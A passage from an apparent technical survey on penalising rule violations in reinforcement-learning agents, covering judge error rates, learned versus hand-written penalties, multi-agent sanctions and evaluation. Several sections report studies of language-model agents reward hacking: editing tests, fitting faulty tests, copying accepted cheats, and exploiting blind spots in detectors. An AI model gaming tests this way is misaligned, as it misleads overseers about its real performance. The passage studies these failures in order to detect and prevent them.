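Errors by the judge change how large the penalty must be. By the break-even rule, the penalty λ must exceed g/(h − f), where g is the task reward gained from the violation, h is the chance that the judge flags a violation, and f is the chance that it flags lawful conduct. If g is 10, h is 0.9 and f is 0.05, λ must exceed about 11.8.

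That penalty is only slightly larger than a perfect judge would require, but the false alarms add up. Suppose a lawful delivery earns 20 points and takes 40 steps, and the judge checks every step. The robot expects to lose 40 × 0.05 × 11.8, or about 24 points, to false alarms, so it would do better to stay at home if the judge never flags an idle robot. If the judge assesses the whole delivery once with the same error rates, the expected loss is only 0.6 points, but the robot then has to work out which step caused the penalty.

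The judge in SocioHack usually agreed with people, but it only had to match strategies with known amendments, which is easier than recognising a new violation. Overman and Bayati's penalty uses several small language models, each of which looks for one kind of wrongdoing. With separate judges, a designer can measure h and f for each norm and set each penalty weight accordingly. The designer should measure h and f again on the trained agent's behaviour, because training may lead the agent towards violations that the judges miss.

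## Comparing hand-written and learned penalties

Hand-written penalties work best when one mechanical test covers every way of breaking a norm. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, comparing the files catches every cheat. Learned penalties work best when people can recognise a violation but cannot list all its forms, as with spoofing or bad driving. Most norms fall between these cases. For these norms, a hand-written penalty usually misses whole kinds of violation, while a learned penalty usually catches some of each kind but also penalises acceptable behaviour.

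### How a detector's errors affect lawful activity

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 20 of which break a norm. A detector catches 90 per cent of the violations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 lawful steps. The agent incurs 18 deserved penalties and 49 undeserved ones, so nearly three-quarters of its penalties are mistakes. The catch rate is realistic, since classifiers for misconduct such as theft and deception in text games caught 89.6 per cent of cases on average in Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*.

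The effect on deterrence is smaller than this suggests. The language-model judge in the earlier example had the same error rates, and making the penalty about 18 per cent larger than a perfect judge would require was enough to compensate for them.

The larger problem is that the agent loses reward on lawful steps. If a violation gains 10 points, the penalty weight must exceed 11.8, and each lawful step then loses 0.59 points on average. An agent that earns 0.5 points per lawful step would do better to stay idle, if the detector never flags idleness. If the agent gave up all 20 violations, its penalties would fall only from 67 to 50.

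The designer can raise the confidence threshold at which the detector flags a step. Suppose it then catches only 60 per cent of violations but wrongly flags just 0.5 per cent of lawful steps. The table compares both settings with a written condition that catches 14 of the 20 violations and never flags a lawful step.

| Violation condition | Deserved penalties | Undeserved penalties | Penalty weight needed | Average loss per lawful step |
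|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 90% and 5% | 18 | 49 | 11.8 | 0.59 |
| Detector, 60% and 0.5% | 12 | 4.9 | 16.8 | 0.08 |
| Written condition | 14 | 0 | 10 for the violations it covers | 0 |

The cautious detector catches fewer violations but penalizes lawful activity only a seventh as much. Raising the penalty weight makes up for missed violations, though it also makes false alarms more harmful.

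This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random. If the violations it misses are all of one kind, the agent can switch to that kind and avoid the penalty, however large the penalty weight is. A written condition always has this weakness because it produces the same result whenever the facts are the same. The agent can replace the 14 violations that the condition detects with more violations like the six it misses.

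### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No experiment seems to have trained agents on the same task with a hand-written and a learned norm penalty and scored both by an independent standard. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) come closest in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*. Over six months, they had students mark every morally significant event in more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games of the 1980s. Each harmful act received a severity rating from 1 to 3.

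They then trained agents that lost 0.5 points for each immoral action. In one version, the students' annotations determined which actions were immoral. In another, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements labelled each action using only a short sentence describing it. They also tried a stronger correction that left the reward unchanged but subtracted 10 from the agent's estimated value for each flagged action. The harm score is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others in one run.

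| Method | Harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, trained model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lower action values, trained model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Lower action values, annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned penalty reduced harm by 31 per cent and the annotated one by 60 per cent, with almost no effect on progress. But the annotations also produced the harm scores, so by definition the annotated penalty had no loopholes. The experiment measures how much less a penalty reduces harm when its violation condition is imperfect. It does not show how well an ordinary hand-written rule would have worked. The agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games, so they had little opportunity to learn sophisticated misconduct.

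A fairer experiment would use a simulator that can calculate the intended penalty for every run, and hide it from the teams designing penalties. With equal working hours, one team would write violation conditions, another would label examples and train a detector, and a third would combine the two approaches. The experimenters would choose each penalty weight by the same search, train several agents per penalty, and keep training long after recorded violations had levelled off. They would then move the agents to new settings, change the norm, and measure how many hours each team needed to restore compliance. Repeating the experiment with a more capable agent would show whether the ranking of the three approaches changes with ability.

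### Violations that nobody listed

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, show how much a written description depends on foresight. They collected 173,561 attempts by a language model to solve programming problems on which it could cheat. The model could edit the tests that checked its answer in only some of the problems.

One detector used 15 hand-picked features of the program and its tests. When the model could edit the tests, this detector ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one 98.8 per cent of the time. When the tests were locked and the model cheated in other ways, the figure was 50 per cent, no better than chance. Adding seven features aimed at those other forms of cheating raised it to 97.3 per cent. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 98.1 per cent with editable tests and 99.7 per cent with locked ones. Jiang and colleagues still had to define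 the forms of cheating so that another language model could label the examples, but did not have to choose the features that would reveal them.

A trained detector still covers only what its examples represent. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) discusses a learned conscience that may have missed deception because its training data did not clearly label white lies and lies by omission as immoral. The choice of label also matters. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on cheating that had succeeded, and when the tests were editable, most of these detectors ranked attempted cheating below honest work more often than above it. A penalty based on them would have done little to discourage failed cheating.

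### Agents that optimise against the penalty

The classic evidence against relying on a learned score comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model's scores as the true measure of quality and trained smaller models to imitate them. They then trained a language model to maximise the imitated score. The true score rose at first and later fell, following the formula

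true gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the imitating model. According to this formula, the gain disappears entirely when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger imitating models and more data gave better results.

A learned penalty can be more robust than this history suggests. Jiang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for passing the visible tests and subtracted λ times a cheating detector's score. They had told the model to pass by any means necessary, and without a penalty 82 to 91 per cent of its passing solutions were cheats. With λ = 10, their best detector cut that share to about 1.5 per cent, and honest passes rose from about 8 to 30 per cent of attempts. Cheating stayed near zero when training continued three times as long. With λ = 0.5, one version of the detector left the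 share of cheats at 81 per cent, because a detected cheat still earned at least 0.5 points while an honest failure earned nothing. A weaker detector stopped suppressing cheating as training went on.

A detector's accuracy on a fixed set of examples does not reliably predict whether it will keep working when an agent is trained against it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied programs that check answers to mathematics problems. They trained one model to be a more accurate checker, but after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning with it, the rewards it gave rose sharply while the answers got worse. The less accurate original model did not fail in this way, and neither did another trained checker.

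Hand-written checks can fail under optimisation too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so every explanation had a true score. The average true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731.

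| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Written check that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.653 |
| Written check that the explanation includes the facts that mattered | 0.692 |

Neither hand-written check deducted anything for irrelevant facts, so the model learned to cite more and more of them. The result for the judge comes from a single run. The damage from the check for sufficient facts is better established because it recurred, though to a smaller degree, in all ten runs of a second implementation.

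Arunkumar and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of ranking error, checkers that overrated bad work did more damage than checkers that underrated good work. The checkers that overrated bad work overlooked one particular fault every time, so the model could learn to commit it. False alarms were the more serious problem in the detector example, where the misses were random.

Li and Shi warn that an agent penalised by a learned judge of compliance will just game the judge instead. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that any condition, hand-written or learned, is unsafe if it consistently overlooks a behaviour the agent can learn. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring before training how often a checker prefers the worse of two examples. Checks during training also help. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correction based on audits reversed a decline in a language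 model's correctness.

### Data and new settings

A learned condition may need thousands of training examples, while a written one needs none, although the designer still needs some examples to test it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, each additional comparison helps less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the improvement M comparisons can support grows roughly with √(log M), so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41 per cent. They also conclude that designers with little data should limit how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. Both studies concern the general quality of answers, but a single clear norm may be easier to learn.

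Learning a norm from penalties alone is harder still, as Li and colleagues found when penalised networks failed to pick up hidden norms reliably.

Whether a penalty transfers to a new setting depends on what it describes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a constraint learned from demonstrations may cover both the forbidden states and the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid them. Suppose careful drivers never come within 20 metres of a pedestrian at a certain speed, because their cars need 20 metres to stop. A penalty learned from them would start too late for a lorry that needs 40 metres. A hand-written penalty for hitting a pedestrian would work for both vehicles, since each agent would learn its own stopping distance.

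Learned penalties transfer more easily when the same words or images have the same meaning in the new setting. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on one set of games and used them in ten others. Killings fell by about 69 per cent when the classifiers fully determined the agent's choices. A hand-written rule about killing would have needed a new list of the relevant commands for each game.

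### Inspecting and changing a norm

People can read and debate a hand-written condition before training, but it may still not work as written. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes how to test checking programs for defects before training, such as a check that ignores the values the agent supplies to a software command. A neural network's condition is much harder to read, so people have to judge it by its outputs. Some methods learn a readable condition instead. *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations and tests them in newly generated environments.

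Changing a written norm may take one edit, while changing a norm learned from labelled examples often means finding and relabelling every affected example. Language-model judges avoid much of this work, and *AdaPRA* (2026) describes reward models designed to follow new written principles without retraining.

However, editing a penalty, whether hand-written or learned, does not change an agent that has finished training, so the designer usually has to retrain it. Mujtaba and colleagues avoid this by using the classifiers to adjust the agent's choices after training, which lets a designer switch norms on and off immediately. These adjustments greatly reduced task performance. Their agent scored 15.6 points with the classifiers and its original policy weighted equally, compared with 29.7 without classifiers and 27.7 for an agent trained with a penalty for harm.

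### Explicit norms over learned labels

Many norms are easy to state, but their violations are hard to detect. A designer can write such a norm by hand and train a model only to detect the facts it mentions. Alcaraz gives the example of two statements, that fences should be white and that a red fence is not white. In a mixed design, a trained model would detect that the robot is looking at a red fence, and the system would infer the violation from the written statements. If the owner later allowed red fences, the designer would change the norm and keep the model.

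Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this design at OpenAI. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of an answer, such as that it refuses the request or criticises the user. Written rules specify which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. The program then fits weights to the statements so that the total reward ranks answers as the rules require:

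total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the probability that statement i is true, and a negative weight wᵢ makes it a penalty. Mu and colleagues compared this model with one trained on people's ratings of answers under the same policy. The figures come from human evaluation.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
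| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and explicit rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the better balance between preventing unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, but the human ratings prevented more unsafe answers. A developer who considers one unsafe answer much worse than several needless refusals might still prefer the ratings.

The researchers needed only 518 labelled answers for the rules, to refine their questions to the grading model. The rules were also easier to correct. The first model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals, and Mu and colleagues had to add more. With explicit rules, a correction to one question applies to every answer. But the method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94 per cent of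 the time, and the smallest only 44 per cent. Mu and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good.

Jiang and colleagues tested a related mixture in which people chose the features and a program learned each feature's weight. The cheating rate was 1.2 per cent after 240 training steps with all 22 features in the penalty, and 10.5 per cent after 120 steps with only the seven features added for the locked tests.

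Written rules can also reduce a detector's false alarms. In Huang and colleagues' study, more than 99 per cent of the answers accepted by the rules for checking mathematics were correct, but the rules also rejected about 14 per cent of correct answers. Having a language model recheck only the rejected answers raised the trained model's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. For a norm, the designer could list conduct that is certainly lawful and apply the detector only to the rest. If the list covered 900 of the 980 lawful steps in the earlier example, undeserved penalties would fall from 49 to 4. The detector would still catch 18 violations, as long as none of the listed conduct could break the norm.

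### Rules that a language model drafts and people check

A language model can also help write the rules. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a reference answer and drafts 7 to 20 criteria for judging other answers to the same question, including pitfalls to avoid. The training program uses these criteria directly as the reward.

How the model drafts the rules affects their quality. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with checklists based on candidate answers produced better models than training with checklists based on the instruction alone, by 2 to 3 percentage points on some tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models each draft a checklist independently, and another model keeps the items that most of them include. If a reference answer fails an essential item, the procedure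 treats that item as a mistake.

The designer of a norm penalty could adapt this last test by checking that no drafted rule penalizes runs known to be lawful. That would catch rules that forbid too much but not rules that forbid too little. Many of the rules that a language model wrote in SocioHack banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. Human reviewers should therefore compare each rule with the norm's written purpose and try to describe a violation that the rule would miss. This review is more practical for norms than for checklists, because a project may need only a few dozen norm rules but thousands of checklists, one for each question.

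## Penalties among several learning agents

The penalty weight calculations so far assume that an agent's gain from breaking a norm stays the same throughout training. When other agents are learning too, that gain changes as their behaviour changes. A penalty that works on a single agent can therefore fail in a group, and penalising only one member of a group can leave that member worse off than before.

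### A penalised prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so both defect and earn 1, although both would earn 3 by cooperating.

Suppose a norm forbids defecting, and the designer subtracts λ for each violation. Defecting gains an agent 2 points if the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) but only 1 point if the other defects (1 instead of 0). The break-even rule therefore gives two thresholds:

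| Penalty for defecting | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 1 and 2 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other defects |
| Above 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

Game theorists call a result stable in this sense a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. With a penalty of 1.5, in one equilibrium the defector earns 3.5 and the cooperator earns 0. In another, both agents choose at random, and each cooperates with probability λ − 1, which is one half here.

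A penalty between the two thresholds can make an agent cooperate in a test but fail to do so once the other agents cooperate. Suppose the designer tests one agent with a penalty of 1.5 against partners that always defect. The agent learns to cooperate, because cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns −0.5. Once its partners have learned to cooperate, it can earn 3.5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The designer therefore has to set the penalty for the situation in which a violation gains the most, which here is when everyone else cooperates.

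If only one of the two agents faces the penalty, the other still does best by defecting. Any penalty above 1 then makes the penalised agent cooperate and earn 0, while its partner earns 5. Without the penalty, each would have earned 1. Similarly, in Sisask and colleagues' driving simulation, cars with high collision penalties were still hit by cars with low ones.

One remedy is to penalise an agent for defecting only when its partner cooperates. If the penalty is above 2, the penalised agent does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, so an unpenalised partner cannot keep exploiting it. But mutual defection becomes stable again even if both agents are penalised, and agents that begin by defecting may never stop.

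*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds to the prisoner's dilemma a penalty that grows with each agent's own record of defections. The paper expects agents that plan ahead to avoid even the lightly punished early violations, but whether they do depends on the sizes of the penalties and the gains from defecting. Suppose an agent loses 0.8 for its first defection, 1.6 for its second and 2.4 for its third. Against a partner that always cooperates, it gains most by defecting twice and then stopping. Its record would deter it earlier only if it expected to defect again later, for example by accident. The paper also suggests that the record could fade over time, in which case the agent could wait and then start defecting again.

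### Choosing between two good conventions

A much smaller penalty can be enough when agents need to agree on a rule and have little to gain by breaking it. Two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep right or both keep left, and either convention works. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty to choose between them. To teach robots to pass on the right, they subtracted a small amount from the reward whenever an oncoming robot was in a zone ahead and to the right. They added similar zones for crossing and overtaking, and reversed them all to teach the left-handed rules.

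The table shows how often pairs of simulated robots followed the right-handed rules, which include overtaking on the left. The extra time is the average delay compared with driving straight to the goal at the preferred speed.

| Training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Penalty for breaking left-handed rules | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
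| Penalty for breaking right-handed rules | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

Without the penalty, the robots developed their own convention, which mixed the two sets of rules. They usually passed on the right, as the right-handed rules require, but tended to overtake on the right too, as the left-handed rules require. The penalised robots still broke the rules when obeying them would have required a long detour. With four robots instead of two, compliance with the right-handed rules fell to between 70 and 88 per cent.

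The penalty zones did not have to be precise, because the desired behaviour lay outside them. Shrinking them by 30 per cent increased the training time from 700 to 1,250 episodes, while larger zones could make training unstable. Exploration mattered more than precision. Chen and colleagues mirrored some of the recorded paths so that the robots would experience both sides, and without this the robots could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. A real robot trained with the right-handed penalty later made ten trips through a busy university building, and its safety driver never had to intervene.

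### A weight that works whatever the others do

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 2 makes cooperation a dominant policy, meaning one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. An agent can learn a dominant policy without predicting the others. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extend their method for computing one agent's weight to find such a penalty for a group:

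1. Hold the other agents' policies fixed, so that each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and compute its best ethical policy.
2. Hold the others to those ethical policies, and compute the weight that makes each agent's own ethical policy its best choice.

A sufficient weight provably exists if every agent has a policy that is the most ethical whatever the others do, and that also serves its own task best among ethical policies. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. A norm of passing on the same side as an oncoming robot does not meet it when both robots choose at once, because the lawful choice then depends on what the other robot chooses.

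Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also require that the same act earn the same ethical reward or penalty whichever agent does it. They consider it unfair to give some agents stronger incentives than others, although their method would still work with unequal weights.

In one example game, agents gather apples to survive. Some gather much more easily than others, and all can use a shared donation box. An agent gets −1 for taking from the box when it already has enough, and +0.7 for donating a surplus apple. A single weight multiplies both amounts. Since a donor also loses 1 point of task reward, a donation is worth making for its own sake only if the weight is above 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

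The exact method cannot handle large games. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, 2025) instead searched for the weight by training five neural-network agents at one weight after another. In their version of the game, the better gatherers pick up an apple in 85 per cent of attempts and the others in 15 per cent.

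| Better gatherers | Weight found | All five survive, with ethical rewards | All five survive, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 98% | 66% |

The weight needed therefore depends on the other agents in the group. The 1.72 that was enough for the other group would probably have failed for the group with two good gatherers, where even 2.34 was too low. A designer who adds or replaces agents should repeat the search, which took seven training runs for each group. Choosing a high weight instead has a drawback, since weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and made them only slightly more ethical.

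The survival rate also does not show how unequally the burden fell. In the group with four good gatherers, the fifth agent usually survived, but its average individual return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the policies that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues had set as the target. The good gatherers had learned to collect apples faster, which left fewer for the weak one, so it was probably short of apples for longer.

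### Who should pay for a joint violation

Sometimes a designer can see that a group has broken a norm but not which agent was responsible. Suppose four robots share a loading bay, and one of them can gain 10 points by leaving a pallet in front of the fire exit. A camera detects the pallet but not which robot left it. If the designer divides a penalty of 12 equally, each robot loses 3, and the one that left the pallet is still 7 points ahead. The total penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter that robot.

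Deducting the full 12 points from every robot deters the culprit but also penalizes the three others for something they did not do. For them, the penalty is like one for an accidental violation. If they can avoid it by staying away from the bay, they may learn to stop working there.

A shared penalty also invites free-riding when only one agent needs to act. Suppose that removing the pallet takes 2 points of effort, and every robot loses 10 if nobody does it. Each robot does best by leaving the work to another. If all of them settle on the same random policy, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting, so

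10 × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2

where p is the chance that a robot acts and n is the number of robots. With two robots, the pallet stays in place 4 per cent of the time. With four, it stays in place 12 per cent of the time, because each robot relies more on the others. Making one robot responsible for the exit solves this, since any penalty above 2 on that robot alone is then enough.

A designer who can simulate alternatives can penalise each agent for the difference it made, by comparing the group's penalty with what it would have been if that agent had not taken part. Suppose the group receives a fixed penalty whenever more than two robots enter a lift. If three enter, any one of them could have prevented the violation by staying out, so each receives the full penalty. But if four enter, no single robot could have prevented it, so none is penalised. Penalising the group for each robot above the limit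 solves this problem, because the excess would fall by one if any one robot stayed out.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on multi-agent systems (MAS), scales each agent's penalty by its responsibility score. The paper likens this method to potential-based shaping and also argues that the method removes undesirable equilibria. Both cannot be strictly true, because potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best for an agent and so leaves every equilibrium in place.

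### Feedback from an institution

Designers can use roles to decide in advance which agent is responsible for which norm. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) defines an institution as a set of norms, such as "a buyer must pay at the till", written in terms of roles, actions and objects. The designer then specifies which agent fills each role. A program tracks whether each norm is fulfilled, violated or neither, and computes rewards from the result.

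One study compared two kinds of feedback for Robby, a simulated robot that had to pick up batteries in a shop and pay for them. Under full adherence, Robby earned 1 point only after fulfilling every norm. In a shop with 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded within four million steps, because Robby rarely completed the whole sequence by chance.

The other kind gave Robby a share of a point each time a norm became fulfilled, plus the point for full adherence. Robby's results then improved steadily, even though it now also had to leave by the door after paying. Some runs still needed more training. It also helped to reduce Robby's input from 162 numbers to 39, mainly by leaving out details of objects that the norms did not mention. With the smaller input, nearly all runs succeeded on the original task when Robby received only the point for full adherence.

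When each change is rewarded, a robot that breaks one norm can still collect the rewards for the rest. Tomic and colleagues therefore stopped all norm rewards after a violation, though ending the run at that point worked slightly better. In both versions, the only penalty is the loss of future rewards, which does not deter an agent that has nothing left to earn.

In the last experiment, a second robot played the seller and had to accept payment at the moment Robby paid. Both robots earned the point for full adherence, and each earned the smaller rewards for norms that named its role. Both robots learned their parts. Neither could free-ride, because the sale failed unless both acted. Tomic and colleagues did not test other ways of dividing the rewards.

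### Sanctions, messages and hints

Agents can also enforce norms on one another. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated a pandemic among 100 agents trained by Q-learning. Under one norm, infected agents were to stay out of public places, and healthy agents could force violators into quarantine, which counted as −1. In some societies, healthy agents also sent messages explaining the likely punishment, showed disapproval, or gave hints that let a violator infer what might happen. Nearby agents could also learn from these reactions.

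| Society | Chance of a sanction | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 0% | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Sanctions only | 38% | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Sanctions and messages | 20% | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Sanctions and disapproval | 20% | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Sanctions and hints | 20% | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Messages replaced nearly half of the sanctions with almost no loss of compliance, which is useful where sanctions do harm. The society with hints did best on every measure, but vaccination, which the norm did not require, probably explains most of the difference in deaths. Tzeng and colleagues also gave that society a different mix of rewards, which included the immediate effect of disapproval as well as the expected punishment, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hints. All communication in the simulation was honest, and every agent could interpret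 it.

Competing agents may be less honest. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing language-model agents that can report one another, where the only sanction is removal. Reports were voluntary and rare, so many violations could go unreported. The paper suggests compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents and small rewards for accurate reports. It also suggests treating reports against direct rivals differently, since the accuser gains from a rival's removal.

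Competitors may also break a norm together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that penalizes a pricing agent when its price exceeds the market average. This discourages an agent from raising its price alone. But if the average covers only the colluding agents' current prices, they can all raise their prices by the same amount without exceeding it. A penalty that compared prices with costs, or with prices in a competitive market, would be harder to evade.

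### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

Punishing one agent in public might deter the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents to test how they react to a teammate's violation. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

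Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. In teams, 94 per cent of those that saw cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass. They can also learn from the rejection that the method is forbidden, but their instructions already forbade it.

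Seeing a cheat may not explain all 59 cases. Agents running the same model cheated in 30 of 68 cases without seeing one, because they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

None of these agents lost any reward, because Vaid did not train the models, and the penalty was only a sentence about someone else. The experiments therefore do not show how agents would behave if training penalised them for copying. But they do show that a designer should not count on one agent's penalty to deter others. Tzeng and colleagues built that deterrence into their simulation by including the effect of observed sanctions in every agent's reward.

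Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record contained one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after a warning from one honest teammate and 2 after warnings from two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

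## Testing a penalised agent before relying on it

Vaid's advice to accept code only after it passes hidden tests also applies to norm penalties. Training records show how often an agent met the written violation condition, so a designer needs separate tests to find out whether it obeys the norm. A sensible order is:

1. Record task success, violations and lawful success separately.
2. Measure violations with a test that played no part in training.
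3. Run the same tests on an agent trained without the penalty and on a planner that knows the norm.
4. Include situations in which the quickest route breaks the norm, and layouts that the agent never saw in training.
5. Train the agent several times from scratch and test every version.
6. Watch the highest-scoring runs for loopholes.
7. Test again with the penalty switched off.
8. Work out how high the true violation rate could still be.

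### Why one combined figure is not enough

Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and a violation loses 5. A robot that always delivers and always breaks the norm averages 5 points per attempted delivery. So does a robot that never breaks the norm but completes only half of its deliveries. A designer who looks only at the combined reward cannot tell them apart.

Separate figures for success and violations don't show how often an agent succeeds without breaking the norm. If a robot finishes 60 per cent of its runs and breaks the norm in 40 per cent, it could have finished anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of all runs without a violation. The designer therefore has to count those runs directly, as NormGym does.

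Cheating can inflate an agent's test score by a large amount. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 language models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating.

### Measuring violations independently

The designer of the robot that shuffles in a doorway could measure how long people wait to get through, instead of whether the robot stands still.

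It is safer to use several measures and compare them with people's judgements. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used extra tests hidden from the agent, language-model judges, and a check for edited test files to look for cheating on programming problems. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

Results also depend on how closely auditors look. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs, while two earlier audits had found it in 0.3 per cent of all runs and 3.4 per cent of successful ones. In the same study, stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the models switched to a different kind of cheating, so checking only for the original kind would have exaggerated the improvement.

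A designer who revises the penalty whenever a test reveals a fault gradually fits the agent to that test, so it is worth keeping some cases back for a final test after the last revision.

### The hidden score in AI Safety Gridworlds

The idea of a score hidden from the agent goes back to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of their worlds, the hidden score is identical to the visible reward, and the agent faces another difficulty, such as a changed layout. In others, the visible reward leaves out something that people care about. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, which earned the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in worlds where it differed from the visible reward.

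The hidden score combines task performance with safety, so, like other combined rewards, it can rank an unsafe agent above an idle one. In one world, reaching the goal earns 50, each step loses 1, and crossing a forbidden tile loses 30. An agent that crosses the tile and reaches the goal in seven steps scores 13, while an agent that stays idle for all 100 steps scores −100. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

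Researchers still use these worlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them, along with text versions that place the same hazards in realistic jobs such as moving a database.

### Comparisons, temptations and new layouts

Testing an agent trained without the penalty shows how often agents break the norm when they aren't penalised for it. If this agent never breaks the norm either, the penalised agent's clean record is not evidence that the penalty works. A planner shows how much success is possible without breaking the norm. It is a program that uses a full description of the world and the norm to search for the best route that complies.

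Suppose lawful success is 5 per cent without the penalty, 40 per cent with it and 95 per cent for the planner. The penalty has produced 35 of the 90 percentage points available. If the planner reached only 45 per cent, the penalised agent would be close to the best possible result, and more training could add little. If the world is too large for a planner, the designer can instead use a capable agent that has been told the norm, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

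The temptations in a test should look like ordinary features of the job. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information stored near the task.

Testing the agent in new layouts shows whether it has learned the norm or only a safe route. In one of Leike and colleagues' worlds, the agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge. The test moves the edges of the lake up or down by one square. An agent that has memorised its moves may walk into the lava, while one that responds to the lava's position can adjust. Where possible, the designer should change one feature at a time so that the cause of a failure is easier to identify.

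### Repeated training and close inspection

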